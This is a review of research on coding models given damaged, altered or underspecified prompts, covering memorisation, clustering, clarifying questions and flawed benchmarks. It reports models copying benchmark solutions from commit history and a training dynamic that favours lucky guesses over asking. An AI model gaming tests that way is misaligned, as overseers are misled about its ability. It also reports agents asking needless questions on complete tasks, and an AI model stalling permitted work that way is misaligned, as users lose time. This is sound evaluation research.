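Ismailov and Asanova conclude that models pass after heavy deletion because they "revert to memorised templates". Their results are compatible with that explanation but don't establish it. All 50 problems came from a public collection, with no unpublished problems for comparison. They also checked only whether each program passed the tests, and did not compare the programs with published solutions or test whether the models could restore the deleted text.

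Masking the function name doesn't settle the question either, because it removes both a description of the task and a possible trigger for recall. Replacing the name with one that is just as informative but doesn't appear in any published problem would better separate the two effects.

Showing that the models had memorised the problems would still not establish that memory explains the tolerance, because a model might be able to recite LeetCode 434 and yet solve the stripped version the same way it would solve a new problem. To estimate how much memory contributes, one would have to delete the same share of text from old and new problems of similar difficulty and compare how much the pass rate falls in each group.

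Sendyka and colleagues' experiment comes closest to answering this question. Models tolerated damaged prompts far less on new problems than on old ones. But the new problems may have been harder, and the models were earlier ones than Ismailov and Asanova tested, so the results can't show how much of the 85% pass rate came from memory.

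## Do models that tolerate deletions also overlook changes of meaning?

Models that tolerate deletions sometimes overlook changes of meaning too, though probably less often than the deletion experiment's other results suggest. Ismailov and Asanova also gave models LeetCode problems in which they had swapped an important word or replaced an ordinary noun with jargon. With the function name intact, 46% of programs still passed the original tests after word swaps, and 56% passed after jargon replacements. Those tests don't measure how many of the passing programs were wrong for the altered task. Studies with new tests found that larger models handle simple reversals well but lose much more accuracy on harder tasks.

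### Ten edits in a row

Both series used the same 50 problems and tests as the deletion series. Claude Sonnet 4 changed one more word of each problem's description at each of ten steps. Its instructions described a professor who wants an exam question that looks much like the last one but "will not pass the same test cases". In the jargon series, the new word also had to reflect an advanced and obscure technical concept.

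Changing "max" to "min" is a typical *meaning-changing edit*, a small change after which a different program is correct. The table gives the median pass rates on the original tests, with the deletion series for comparison:

| Edit | Name kept | Name masked | Course over the ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words deleted | 85% | 65% | Flat with the name; a late collapse without it |
| Noun replaced by jargon | 56% | 46% | Down 25–35 points at the first step, then level at about 50% |
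| Word swapped | 46% | 34% | Falls throughout, to below 30% for most models with the name and the low 20s without it |

Ismailov and Asanova say that 54% of programs reacted to the word swaps. But the models had already failed 8–15% of the unedited problems, so the swaps account for only about 39 to 46 of those 54 percentage points.

They conclude that models respond to short, decisive edits but ignore jargon and fall back on the familiar solution. The curves only partly support this. A single obscure word lowered scores by 25–35 points, so models did not simply ignore it. The curve may have levelled off after that because a second or third obscure word for the same thing changes the task very little, whereas ten swaps can take it far from the original.

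The end of the word-swap curve also covers fewer problems than the start, because a series stopped when an edit produced a description that had already appeared, such as when one swap undid another. Judging by the counts, this removed 121 of the 550 prompts in each name setting, so at least 13 of the 50 problems must have dropped out before the last step. The effect of masking the name is also uncertain, because the masked and unmasked curves are only 3 to 6 points apart in the step-by-step account, which is hard to reconcile with a 12-point gap between the medians.

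### LeetCode 434 with graphemes

The jargon series included LeetCode 434, which defines a segment as a contiguous sequence of non-space characters. The editing model replaced "characters" with five other words in turn:

- **scalars**, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters
- **glyphs**, the shapes that a font draws
- **graphemes**, what a reader sees as single characters
- **phonemes**, the distinct sounds of a language
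- **morphemes**, the smallest units of meaning, such as "un" in "unhappy"

All six models still wrote a program that splits the string at spaces, and it passed the original tests every time. Ismailov and Asanova call this full regression to the known task and argue that the new terms should have ruled out the old program.

For most of the terms, though, the old program is still right, because it counts the runs between spaces, whatever they are made of. "Hello, my name is John" has five segments whether they consist of characters, glyphs or graphemes. "Unhappy dogs" contains four morphemes but still only two runs. "Phonemes" is the exception because a written string contains no sounds, and fluent speech often has no gaps between words. A careful programmer might ask what the user meant, but the prompt required code, and splitting at spaces would be a sensible guess.

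### What the original tests can't show

One-word swaps can affect a task in different ways, as in these three invented examples for the same problem. Replacing "contiguous" with "unbroken" changes nothing. Replacing "non-space" with "non-comma" changes the correct answer for "Hello, my name is John" from 5 to 2. Replacing "number" with "length" in "return the number of segments" makes the task unclear, because five segments have five lengths and the function returns only one number. The old program is correct after the first swap, wrong after the second and a guess at the intended task after the third, but it passes the original tests in all three cases.

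Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that some of their altered problems may have been compatible with the original tests, but they do not estimate how many. They asked the editing model for changes that would break those tests, but the LeetCode 434 series shows that it did not always produce them.

A failure is just as hard to interpret. The program may solve the new task, or it may solve neither task. Tests written for the altered task would separate these outcomes:

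| Original tests | New tests | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The edit left the old answer valid, or no test distinguishes the two tasks |
| Pass | Fail | The model kept the old answer |
| Fail | Pass | The model adapted |
| Fail | Fail | The model solved neither task |

The agreement between models suggests that whether a model passed depended a lot on the particular edit. In the word-swap series with the name intact, the three models all passed or all failed on 62% of prompts. If each had passed 46% of the time independently, they would have agreed on only about 25%. High agreement is to be expected if many swaps left the old answer valid, but it could also arise if all three models tended to miss the same changes or found the same problems hard.

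Keeping the function name can also make an altered prompt contradict itself. If a function is still called findMax but the description now asks for the minimum, a programmer might well suspect a mistake in the description. Masking the name removes the contradiction, and it lowered the pass rate in both series. That fits the idea that names lead models to solve the old task, but the original tests can't show whether the additional failures were correct solutions to the new one.

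### An older problem in machine learning

The idea that a model can be too stable is older than these experiments. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Jia and Liang described models that answer questions about a text as "overly stable" when an edit changes the meaning.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, gave a general definition and tested it on image classifiers. Let D(x) be the classifier's answer for an input x, and o(x) the answer of an oracle, such as a human judge. The classifier is too invariant if a change from x to x* produces

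o(x*) ≠ o(x) but D(x*) = D(x)

Oversensitivity, the more familiar fault, occurs when the classifier's answer changes but the oracle's does not. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated the opposite fault by constructing images with completely different content for which a network gave exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes. They attribute this to the standard training objective, which does not require a network to use every relevant feature if a few predict the label well.

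For language, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, searched for changes to a question that left a model's answer the same but made it more confident. Asked which city in Victoria is called the cricket ground of Australia, the model answered "Melbourne" with a confidence of 0.63. When they replaced "Australia" with "the Delhi Metro Rail Corporation Limited", its confidence rose to 0.75. By trying a small number of one-word replacements, they found such a case for more than 60% of questions. Because they searched for failures deliberately, this figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary edit would cause one.

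Welbl and colleagues also inspected a sample of the altered questions and found that the old answer was still correct for some, such as one in which "every year" replaced "annual". New tests can show whether the old answer to an altered coding task is still correct.

### Altered tasks with new tests

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence for code in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*. They started with the 378 tasks of MBPP+ and the 1,140 of BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark in which programs have to call many different library functions. For each task, they had GPT-5 change one piece of logic in the reference solution and then write a matching description. Four experienced programmers reviewed the altered tasks and judged 91% of those from MBPP+ and 79% of those from BigCodeBench to be about as difficult as the originals.

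GPT-5 could also rename the function if the old name would mislead, which avoids the contradiction in the word-swap series. These are the pass@1 scores for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open-weight family from 2024:

| Model size | MBPP+, original | MBPP+, altered | BigCodeBench, original | BigCodeBench, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 57.7% | 45.5% | 22.8% | 9.6% |
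| 7 billion | 68.5% | 62.7% | 38.0% | 19.6% |
| 32 billion | 75.1% | 77.2% | 44.0% | 27.0% |

The loss on the simple tasks disappeared in the largest model, but that model still lost well over a third of its score on BigCodeBench. Llama 4 Maverick, from 2025, shows the same contrast, with relative losses of 3% on MBPP+ and 40% on BigCodeBench.

The kind of edit mattered as well. Reversals, such as changing "max" to "min", did not hurt the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP+, where it solved 72% of the 68 original tasks and 81% of the reversed ones. Changes to a constraint, such as a bound or the step of a loop, lowered its score from 64% to 49%. On BigCodeBench, reversals lowered its score from 44% to 28%, although only 50 tasks were of this kind. In 2022, Codex solved only three of 20 HackerRank problems with changed goals, so the MBPP+ results suggest progress on simple tasks.

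New wording alone doesn't explain the losses. When Zhang and colleagues had the descriptions reworded without changing the task, the Qwen models lost nothing on MBPP+ and an average of 5% of their score on BigCodeBench, compared with 46% for the altered tasks. But the reworded tasks kept their original tests, so this control can't rule out faults in the new tests for the altered tasks.

One of their own examples may contain such a fault. The original MBPP+ task is to convert a number to binary, so 8 becomes "1000", and the altered version reverses the digits to give "0001". Qwen2.5-Coder-32B passed the original and failed the altered version. The new reference solution removes the first two characters of Python's binary notation and reverses the rest, which works for 8 but turns −8 into "0001b". The original test inputs seem to include negative numbers, because Midolo and colleagues found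 that a prompt for what appears to be the same task had to mention the minus sign before GPT-4o mini could pass. Zhang and colleagues ran the new solution on the original inputs to get the expected outputs, so checking the solution against those outputs can't reveal the fault. If any input was negative, a model that followed the new instruction sensibly would fail.

The new tests also don't show how many of the failing programs solve the original task instead. To estimate that, Zhang and colleagues multiply a model's relative loss by the average similarity between its programs and the original solutions. But a correct program for the altered task should also look much like the original solution, since only one piece of logic has changed. Running the failing programs on the original tests would be more informative.

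Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on reference solutions more than doubled the combined index on held-out BigCodeBench tasks, from 0.07 to 0.18. Most of the increase came from greater similarity. The number of altered tasks the model solved barely changed, from about 37 to 35 out of 228, so the higher index is poor evidence that fine-tuning made the model less able to adapt.

### Reasoning before answering

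Ismailov and Asanova found that the reasoning models passed the original tests slightly more often than the others, by 4.0 points after jargon and by a statistically insignificant 1.6 points after word swaps. They take the jargon result as a sign that reasoning doesn't help models notice small changes and may even make them less sensitive to them.

That comparison is weak because only Claude Sonnet 4 appeared both with and without its thinking mode, while the other pairs compared different models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that is better at programming will also pass the original tests more often whenever an edit leaves the old answer valid. The reasoning models attempted only the masked prompts, so it is unknown how they would handle a misleading name.

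Ismailov and Asanova also compared the reasoning text at each step of the jargon series with the text for the original prompt. They converted the texts into vectors and measured the distance between them, where 0 means no difference and anything above about 0.30 reads noticeably differently. More than half of the texts at a distance of at least 0.30 still came with a program that passed the original tests. Ismailov and Asanova call these changes "narrative noise". But if using the word "graphemes" doesn't change the correct answer, a model should discuss graphemes and still write the original program. They also report no comparison between two runs on the same prompt, which would produce different texts anyway at a temperature of 0.7.

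Stronger evidence that reasoning can make matters worse comes from outside programming. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered 84 maths questions and wrote 80 variants of well-known puzzles, each with its own correct answer. Several of their models can run with reasoning on or off, which allows a fairer comparison. The pass@1 scores on the puzzles and on the 34 questions adapted from the AIME maths contest were:

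| Model | Puzzles, reasoning off | Puzzles, reasoning on | AIME, reasoning off | AIME, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 29.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 50.7% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 52.2% | 46.1% |

One puzzle changes the problem behind the Fibonacci sequence, in which pairs of rabbits breed every month, by making the first pair "permanently infertile". The number of rabbits therefore never changes, and the model gave that answer with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it rejected the literal reading as trivial, inferred that the rabbits must be temporarily infertile, and produced the Fibonacci sequence. It had detected the change but treated it as a mistake, much as it might correct a typing error.

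Limiting Qwen3-32B's reasoning to 2,000 tokens raised its score on the altered AIME questions from 30% to 51%, but lowered its score on the originals from 73% to 29%. Telling the model that the question contained no typing errors also raised its score on the altered questions, but by less. Jang and colleagues limit their conclusions to maths and puzzles, and the size of the effect varies so much between models that it can't be assumed to apply to code without testing.

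### When the altered text is also damaged

Sendyka and colleagues tried two hand-written variants of a LeetCode problem that asks for the combined median of two sorted arrays. One variant asked for the separate median of each array and did not state that the arrays were sorted, but all five models returned the usual program for a single median. The other variant described two sorted arrays joined end to end and asked which had more elements, and all five solved it.

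After random damage to the text of the second variant, none of the five answered it. Three answered the familiar median question instead, and two wrote unrelated programs. Sendyka and colleagues report similar outcomes for other problems but give no counts. They take this as evidence that recall of known problems outweighs genuine error correction. However, the same thing would happen if the damage had removed the words that distinguish the variant, because the remaining text would then fit the well-known problem better than the variant.

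## What goes wrong when the missing detail matters?

When a missing detail matters, the user can end up with code that runs and reads well but depends on a choice nobody deliberately made. If the model writes the program several times and the versions agree, that is weak evidence that it understood the task, because Richter and Papadakis found in July 2026 that models often agree on a wrong reading.

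### The maximum of a mixed list

Their main example is MBPP/294, the task for which Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept returning the largest number of any kind instead of the largest whole number. The model's reading takes one line of logic (this version is an illustration, not the model's output):

```
def max_val(items):
    return max(x for x in items if isinstance(x, (int, float)))
```

Suppose a shop keeps records like ["pear", 3, 7.5, 5], which list a product's name, Monday's sales, the price and Tuesday's sales. The shop wants the best day's sales, 5, but the function returns the price, 7.5.

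| Reading of "maximum value" | ["pear", 3, 7.5, 5] | ["pear", 3, 5] |
|---|---|---|
| Largest whole number | 5 | 5 |
| Largest number of any kind | 7.5 | 5 |
| Last string in dictionary order | "pear" | "pear" |

A reviewer with only the task description would have no reason to object to this code. It would also pass any test without a decimal in the list, like the one in the last column.

Even "largest whole number" is ambiguous in Python, which treats True and False as whole numbers. *Replay the Curvature* (2026) reports that on a HumanEval task that asks for the whole numbers in a mixed list, one compressed version of Qwen3.5-397B excluded True and False, while another kept them, as the canonical solution does. Both versions' reasoning included the question of whether to count True and False, and both then chose an interpretation themselves.

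Choices like these are common. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) reports at least two unstated assumptions in each of 180 generated programs, and an average of 3.8. Most are probably harmless, which makes the harmful ones harder to spot.

### Disagreement as a sign of a gap

*Semantic clustering* is a way to look for such choices without knowing the right answer. A tool has the model write several programs for the same description, runs them all on the same inputs and groups the ones that behave alike. Two programs P and P′ belong to the same cluster if, for every input x in the test set T,

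P(x) = P′(x)

If six of ten programs for MBPP/294 returned 7.5 for the shop's record and four returned 5, the programs would form two clusters, and the tool would classify the description as underspecified.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, worked out what disagreement can prove. Let E be the chance that a generated program gives the wrong output on a typical input, and I the chance that two generated programs give different outputs. Two programs can only differ if at least one of them is wrong, so

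I ≤ 2E

When programs generated for the same task disagree, at least one is wrong. Comparing ten programs per task revealed about two-thirds of the tasks on which 16 models made errors (69% on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval).

The method is guaranteed to give no false alarms only if each task has a single correct behaviour. If a user doesn't care what a function returns for an empty list, two programs can differ there and both be acceptable. The inequality also works in only one direction, so when all the programs agree, I is zero but E could be anything from 0 to 100%.

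*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses clustering to decide when a model should ask the user a question. A language model writes some test inputs, and a script makes many more by changing them slightly, for example by adding 1 to a number. The model then writes several programs, and the system clusters them by how they behave on these inputs. If they all behave the same way, the system returns one of them. Otherwise, it shows the model one program from each cluster and has it ask the user about the differences. The system adds the answers to the description, and the model writes the final program.

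For the request "Write a function to sort a list of elements", ChatGPT on its own wrote code that sorted in descending order and failed the tests. With ClarifyGPT, it first generated a question about whether the order should be ascending or descending, and its code then passed. GPT-Engineer, an open-source tool that generates questions for every task, produced five, including one about the programming language.

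ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of 427 MBPP tasks as ambiguous. When ten people answered its questions, GPT-4's pass@1 rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. But they could see each task's tests, so their answers could include details that a real user wouldn't think to mention. In a larger experiment with simulated users, GPT-4's average score rose from 68.0% to 75.8% when the prompts included three worked demonstrations, but only to 68.6% without them.

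*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) presents SpecFix, a tool that rewrites the description instead of asking the user. SpecFix samples 20 programs, groups them into clusters by behaviour, and checks each cluster against the worked examples in the description. It chooses the largest cluster that satisfies all the examples. If no cluster does, a model repairs a program until it satisfies them. The model then makes a small change to the description to favour the chosen behaviour and exclude the others.

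SpecFix changed about 24% of the descriptions in MBPP+ and HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. Across all tasks, it raised the pass@1 of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by an average of 3.6 points. (The paper reports an absolute increase of 4.3%, but its scores show that this is the relative increase.)

Most of the benefit came from the examples. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, reducing disagreement alone improved pass@1 by 0.9%, matching the examples alone by 4.2%, and doing both by 6.8%. That makes sense, because disagreement can show that a prompt has several readings but not which one the user wants.

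One of their cases also shows that clustering alone can miss an error when every program makes the same one. The task asked for a function that deletes "repeating" connections from a graph, which could mean every connection that appears more than once or only the later copies. All 20 of DeepSeek-V3's programs deleted only the later copies, although the example in the description showed the other reading.

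### When every program makes the same choice

Richter and Papadakis measured how often this happens with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, all from 2025, at a temperature of 0.8. The underspecified tasks were Larbi and colleagues' ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory rewrites of 378 MBPP+ tasks, plus Akli and colleagues' versions of HumanEval+ and 182 recent LiveCodeBench problems.

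A task counted as *semantically collapsed* if every sampled program behaved the same way on the benchmark's test inputs. The collapse was detrimental if that behaviour was also wrong. With ten samples, the share of rewritten MBPP tasks that collapsed was:

| Rewrite | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 59.8% | 50.3% | 73.0% |
| Incomplete | 66.1% | 56.1% | 50.3% |
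| Contradictory | 64.6% | 57.1% | 57.4% |

Underspecification made the programs disagree about 2.8 times as much on average, but on half to three-quarters of the tasks they didn't disagree at all. A tool that relied on disagreement would have found no sign of a gap in those tasks.

Extra samples helped some models more than others. Increasing the number of samples from 10 to 25 lowered the share of collapsed ambiguous tasks from 73.0% to 23.8% for Qwen3, but only from 59.8% to 52.6% for Claude. Even with 25 attempts, Claude wrote a passing program for 52% of the ambiguous tasks, compared with 85% of the originals.

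Collapse is harmless when the shared behaviour is the intended one. But the models settled on a single wrong behaviour for 23–55% of the rewritten MBPP tasks, compared with 10–11% of the originals. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 10–16% for the originals. The wider range is probably right, since the smallest reported increase, a factor of 1.45, would otherwise lead to a rate well below 23%.)

The upper end of the 23–55% range probably overstates the danger. A program that follows some of the contradictory rewrites will fail the original tests. If ten programs all crash because an incomplete rewrite omits the function's interface, they could count as agreeing. The ambiguous rewrites are the fairest test of the three, and on those GPT-4.1-mini's rate of detrimental collapse roughly doubled, from 11.1% to 23.0%.

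On HumanEval, detrimental collapse was rarer but rose by a factor of up to 3.7. On LiveCodeBench, it was as high as 32% with the original text and hardly changed, which fits Akli and colleagues' finding that removing a requirement does little harm there. The high starting rate must have causes other than missing detail, most obviously difficulty.

Mismatched input formats may also contribute to detrimental collapse. When Richter and Papadakis replaced the benchmark's test inputs with ones written by a language model, Claude's detrimental collapse on the LiveCodeBench tasks fell by about half. They think the new inputs were closer to how the model interpreted the task. If the programs were written for a different format from the benchmark's, they would all have crashed on its inputs and so looked the same.

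The study covers only small Python programs, and the researchers introduced the gaps deliberately. It shows that models often agree on a wrong reading in these tests, but not how often this happens with real requests.

### What ten matching programs can rule out

Even without these problems, a small sample proves little. If the model has a probability ε of writing a program that behaves differently, the chance that k independent samples all miss it is (1 − ε)ᵏ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, one needs

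(1 − ε)ᵏ ≤ 0.05, so k ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − ε)

Valentin and colleagues derived this bound, and Richter and Papadakis used it to work out how many samples a tool would need. The costs are their estimates for running all 378 MBPP+ tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Matching programs | Alternatives ruled out at 95% confidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Those with more than a 45% chance | $6.52 |
| 10 | More than 26% | $13.04 |
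| 25 | More than 11% | $32.60 |
| About 300 | More than 1% | $391 |

Even after ten matching programs, there could still be a one-in-four chance that the next one would behave differently. In the earlier countSegments example, the URL interpretation had a weight of 10%. A temperature of 0.7 would reduce that to about 5%, so ten samples would miss it about 60% of the time.

The bound also describes only what the model is likely to write, which may have little to do with what the user wants. If nearly all users of a company's software mean URL segments but the model almost never writes that program, all 300 samples will probably follow the same wrong reading. Raising the temperature makes rare readings more likely without using more compute, but it had only a small effect. On the original MBPP tasks, raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced GPT-4.1-mini's detrimental collapse from 15.1% to 10.3%.

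### Questions that miss the gap

Richter and Papadakis also simulated conversations with a system like ClarifyGPT. GPT-4.1-mini's results match the figures for these conversations. When its programs for a task disagreed, the model asked a question, and a language model that knew the intended program answered it. The questions continued until the programs agreed.

| Tasks | Pass rate without questions | Pass rate with questions | Pass rate with the original text | Wrong answer and no question |
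|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% | 23.0% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% | 32.3% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% | 49.7% |
| HumanEval | 71.4% | 82.9% | 84.1% | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% | 31.9% |

Asking questions recovered nearly all of the loss on HumanEval but less than half of it on MBPP. In 11–49.7% of cases, depending on the benchmark, the model gave the simulated user a wrong program without asking a question.

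Detrimental collapse became more common as the conversations went on, rising from 23.0% to 48.7% on the ambiguous tasks. A conversation ended only when all the programs agreed, so by the end every failed task counted as a collapse. The increase therefore doesn't show that questions made the model worse.

Silence was only part of the problem. The model asked nothing in 48.7% of those failures, but it asked at least one question in the rest. Its questions came from differences between its own programs, and those differences may have nothing to do with the real mistake. Suppose all the programs for MBPP/294 look for the largest number of any kind, but some count True as 1 and others ignore it. The model would ask the shop about True, and the shop would still get the price of pears whatever it answered.

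### Benchmarks that reward a lucky guess

A wrong guess about a missing detail can harm a user, but a benchmark gives full credit for a guess that happens to match its hidden tests. OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro shows how common tasks with this problem can be. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 (27.4% of the public tasks) were broken. Software engineers separately reviewed the flagged tasks, with five engineers per task, and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken.

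Some of the broken tasks had hidden tests that enforced requirements the description didn't mention and nobody could reasonably infer. Others had tests that accepted only one implementation, contradicted the description, or were too weak to catch an incomplete fix. In one task, the description's examples put one space at the start of a line but the tests required two, so a model that followed the description exactly would fail.

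These flaws remained despite the benchmark creators' efforts to prevent them. Scale Labs says experts added context to underspecified tasks instead of discarding them. An independent review of 100 tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, had already found a test that required a wrong answer. The project had a bug that made "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the benchmark had copied the tests from before the fix.

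Models must have passed some of these faulty tasks. The top-scoring model passed 80.3% of the benchmark, but by the agents' count only 72.6% of the tasks were sound. Even if it solved every sound task, it must also have passed faulty tasks making up 7.7% of the benchmark. Weak tests, which the agents found in 4.1% of tasks, could explain some of those passes. The model must have passed the other 3.6% of the benchmark or more, at least about 26 tasks, even though the tests were too strict or the description was incomplete or misleading. By the engineers' figures, the minimum is about 37 tasks.

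A model may pass such a task by luck, by following a convention in the surrounding code, or by remembering the published fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that some models had copied the solution from the project's commit history, its record of past changes.

Newer models also miss requirements that are stated in the description. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined 4,487 attempts in which models such as GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed tasks on five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro. An AI agent wrote new tests based on each description and kept only those that the reference solution passed. After a second agent checked the tests, 34.4% of the attempts failed at least one.

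The researchers tried not to blame models for gaps in the prompt. For example, one task asked for output files but didn't make clear that a file's path might contain a colon. Many attempts couldn't handle such a path, and they recorded this as a fault in the task description. The 34.4% therefore mostly measures carelessness about what the prompt requires, not bad guesses about what it leaves out. But the two are hard to separate, because the researchers also count requirements that follow from the project's documentation.

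### When a default is good enough

Still, asking about every gap would exhaust the user, since the average program has nearly four unstated assumptions, and a sensible default often saves time. Yang and colleagues found that models met 65% of the requirements in developers' existing prompts even when the prompts left them out. Listing more requirements in a prompt could also reduce performance on them by 19%.

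Whether a default is worth the risk depends on three things: the chance p that it is right, the cost C of a wrong choice and the cost Q of answering a question. Writing the code straight away is better on average if

(1 − p) × C < Q

Suppose the default is right 95% of the time and a question takes the user one minute to answer. If the missing detail is the order of a list, and the user would notice a mistake at once and could fix it in two minutes, guessing takes up an average of six seconds of the user's time. If the missing detail is a rounding rule in a payroll system, and a mistake would take ten hours to fix, guessing takes up an average of 30 minutes.

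Defaults work best when they follow a widely shared convention and the user will notice a mistake quickly and can easily undo it. A one-off script often meets these conditions, but a product that depends on a model's defaults may not. Yang and colleagues found that unstated requirements were almost twice as likely as stated ones to be met much less often after a model update.

A wrong choice also does more damage when later work depends on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of twenty requests from the histories of real projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests in isolation completed only about half of the chains. Verified agent code was nearly as good a base for later requests as human code, so the failures came mainly from mistakes that the agents hadn't noticed. Not all of those mistakes involved missing details, but a wrong default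 can affect later work in the same way.

The model may also misjudge p. Agreement between samples can be a misleading estimate, since for MBPP/294 it would suggest a value near 100% for a choice that fails the tests. *AssumptionMiner* proposes a safeguard that takes less effort, in which the model lists its assumptions alongside the code. If the list said that the function includes decimals, the shop could catch the mistake even if every sample had made it. This would require the model to recognise the choice as an assumption and someone to read the list.

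## When do models ask about a gap instead of guessing?

Coding models rarely ask about a gap unless their instructions invite questions. Even then, most miss many gaps or ask about tasks that have no gaps. Results from October 2026 show that newer models such as GPT-5.5 still miss most gaps in short tasks. When models ask, the answers restore much of the lost performance, though seldom all of it.

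### Why tests favour a guess

A benchmark that accepts only code gives a question the same score as a wrong program. This affected Wu and Fard's results for Okanagan, a system they built on ChatGPT 3.5 that drafts a program, asks about anything unclear and then rewrites the program. On the original HumanEval tasks, ChatGPT alone passed 65.6% and Okanagan passed 27.5%, because the benchmark graded the first response and Okanagan's was often a question. If its code was otherwise as good as ChatGPT's, Okanagan must have asked about roughly 58% of the tasks, even though they were complete and needed no questions. On tasks that Wu and Fard had deliberately made unclear, where a second model answered the questions, Okanagan passed 39.6% and ChatGPT passed 31.3%.

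The earlier rule for when to guess assumed that an answer from the user always leads to a correct program. To drop that assumption, suppose a correct program is worth 1, a wrong one costs c and answering a question costs q. A guess is right with probability p, and a program written after an answer is right with probability r. The expected values are

guess: p − (1 − p)c

ask: r − (1 − r)c − q

so asking is better when

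(r − p)(1 + c) > q

To illustrate with invented figures, let p = 0.6, r = 0.9, c = 2 and q = 0.2. Guessing is worth −0.2 to the user and asking is worth 0.5. A code-only benchmark would give the guess an expected score of 0.6 and the question 0. With these values of r, c and q, asking is better for the user whenever the guess has less than an 83% chance of being right.

The formula also shows that asking is a waste of time if the model couldn't write the program even with every requirement, because r is then hardly higher than p. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's own predictions. An answer from the user reduces only the first kind.

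If a benchmark gives no credit for questions, training on its test results can teach a model to guess instead of asking. Reinforcement learning makes attempts with above-average scores more likely. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, with three guesses that pass, five that fail and two questions. Training then makes the three lucky guesses more likely and discourages the questions as strongly as the failed guesses. Edwards and Schuster (2026) note in *Ask or Assume?* that developers have mainly optimised current agents to work on their own. Such training is a plausible reason why models ask so little, but a direct test would have to compare the same model before and after it.

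### Short tasks with a missing detail

Besides the random deletions described earlier, HumanEvalComm contains 762 task descriptions that software engineers edited by hand to be ambiguous, contradictory, incomplete or a mix of these. The prompt let models either write code or ask questions. When the description was incomplete, ChatGPT 3.5 asked questions 32% of the time, DeepSeek Coder 49% and CodeQwen1.5 only 1%.

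Not asking was reasonable in some of these cases. One incomplete description reads "Return list with elements incremented", with "by 1" and the examples removed. Wu and Fard meant every edit to make a question necessary, but programmers usually take "increment" to mean adding 1.

The model that supplied the answers was also unreliable. People who checked a sample found that it had often revealed the missing information to models that hadn't asked for it. It did so in 33–41% of cases where an open-weight model asked nothing, so those models' pass rates on the edited tasks are probably too high.

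Letting a model ask about gaps doesn't help if it can't recognise them. Larbi and colleagues had seven models from 2023 and 2024 classify task descriptions as clear or unclear. The models scored between −0.1 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model asks about the right thing. Two PhD students deleted necessary details from 419 LiveCodeBench problems, leaving one to three gaps in each, and recorded the question a model should ask about each gap. In one problem, the program must compute "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. At each turn, the model must either ask one question or write the program.

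The deletion experiment left open whether more reasoning helps models spot gaps. In tests of six models, it barely helped, although it improved the code. Models also did much worse when a task had several gaps.

Four newer models attempted the same benchmark in Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*. They used low reasoning effort and could ask up to five questions per task. The set also included 80 complete tasks, on which any question was needless:

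| Model | Share of gaps it asked about | Share of its questions that addressed a new gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.8% | 44.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.0% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.1% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.3% | 20.6% |

Even Gemini 3.1 Pro missed more than two-thirds of the gaps. GPT-5.5 asked the most relevant questions but asked too few of them.

The same paper tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenHands. Claude Code raised 6.3% of the gaps with the user and asked a needless question on 5% of the complete tasks. OpenHands raised 8.4% of the gaps and asked needless questions on 32.5% of the complete tasks. Both agents ran on a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, so the results don't show how Claude Code behaves with Anthropic's own models.

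### Agents with a vague bug report

A coding agent can also search the project for missing information, which complicates the decision to ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied this with the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o summarized each bug report, keeping the general problem but leaving out the details needed to solve it. It also played the user, answering questions from the full report and replying "I don't have that information" to anything the report didn't cover.

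When the prompt said nothing about questions, the agents almost never asked any. The researchers then gave each agent either a full report or a summary, with one of three instructions. The neutral version told it to ask if anything was unclear, the moderate one to check carefully for missing details, and the strong one that its success depended on having them. Each cell shows the share of summaries on which the agent failed to ask, followed by the share of full reports on which it asked needlessly:

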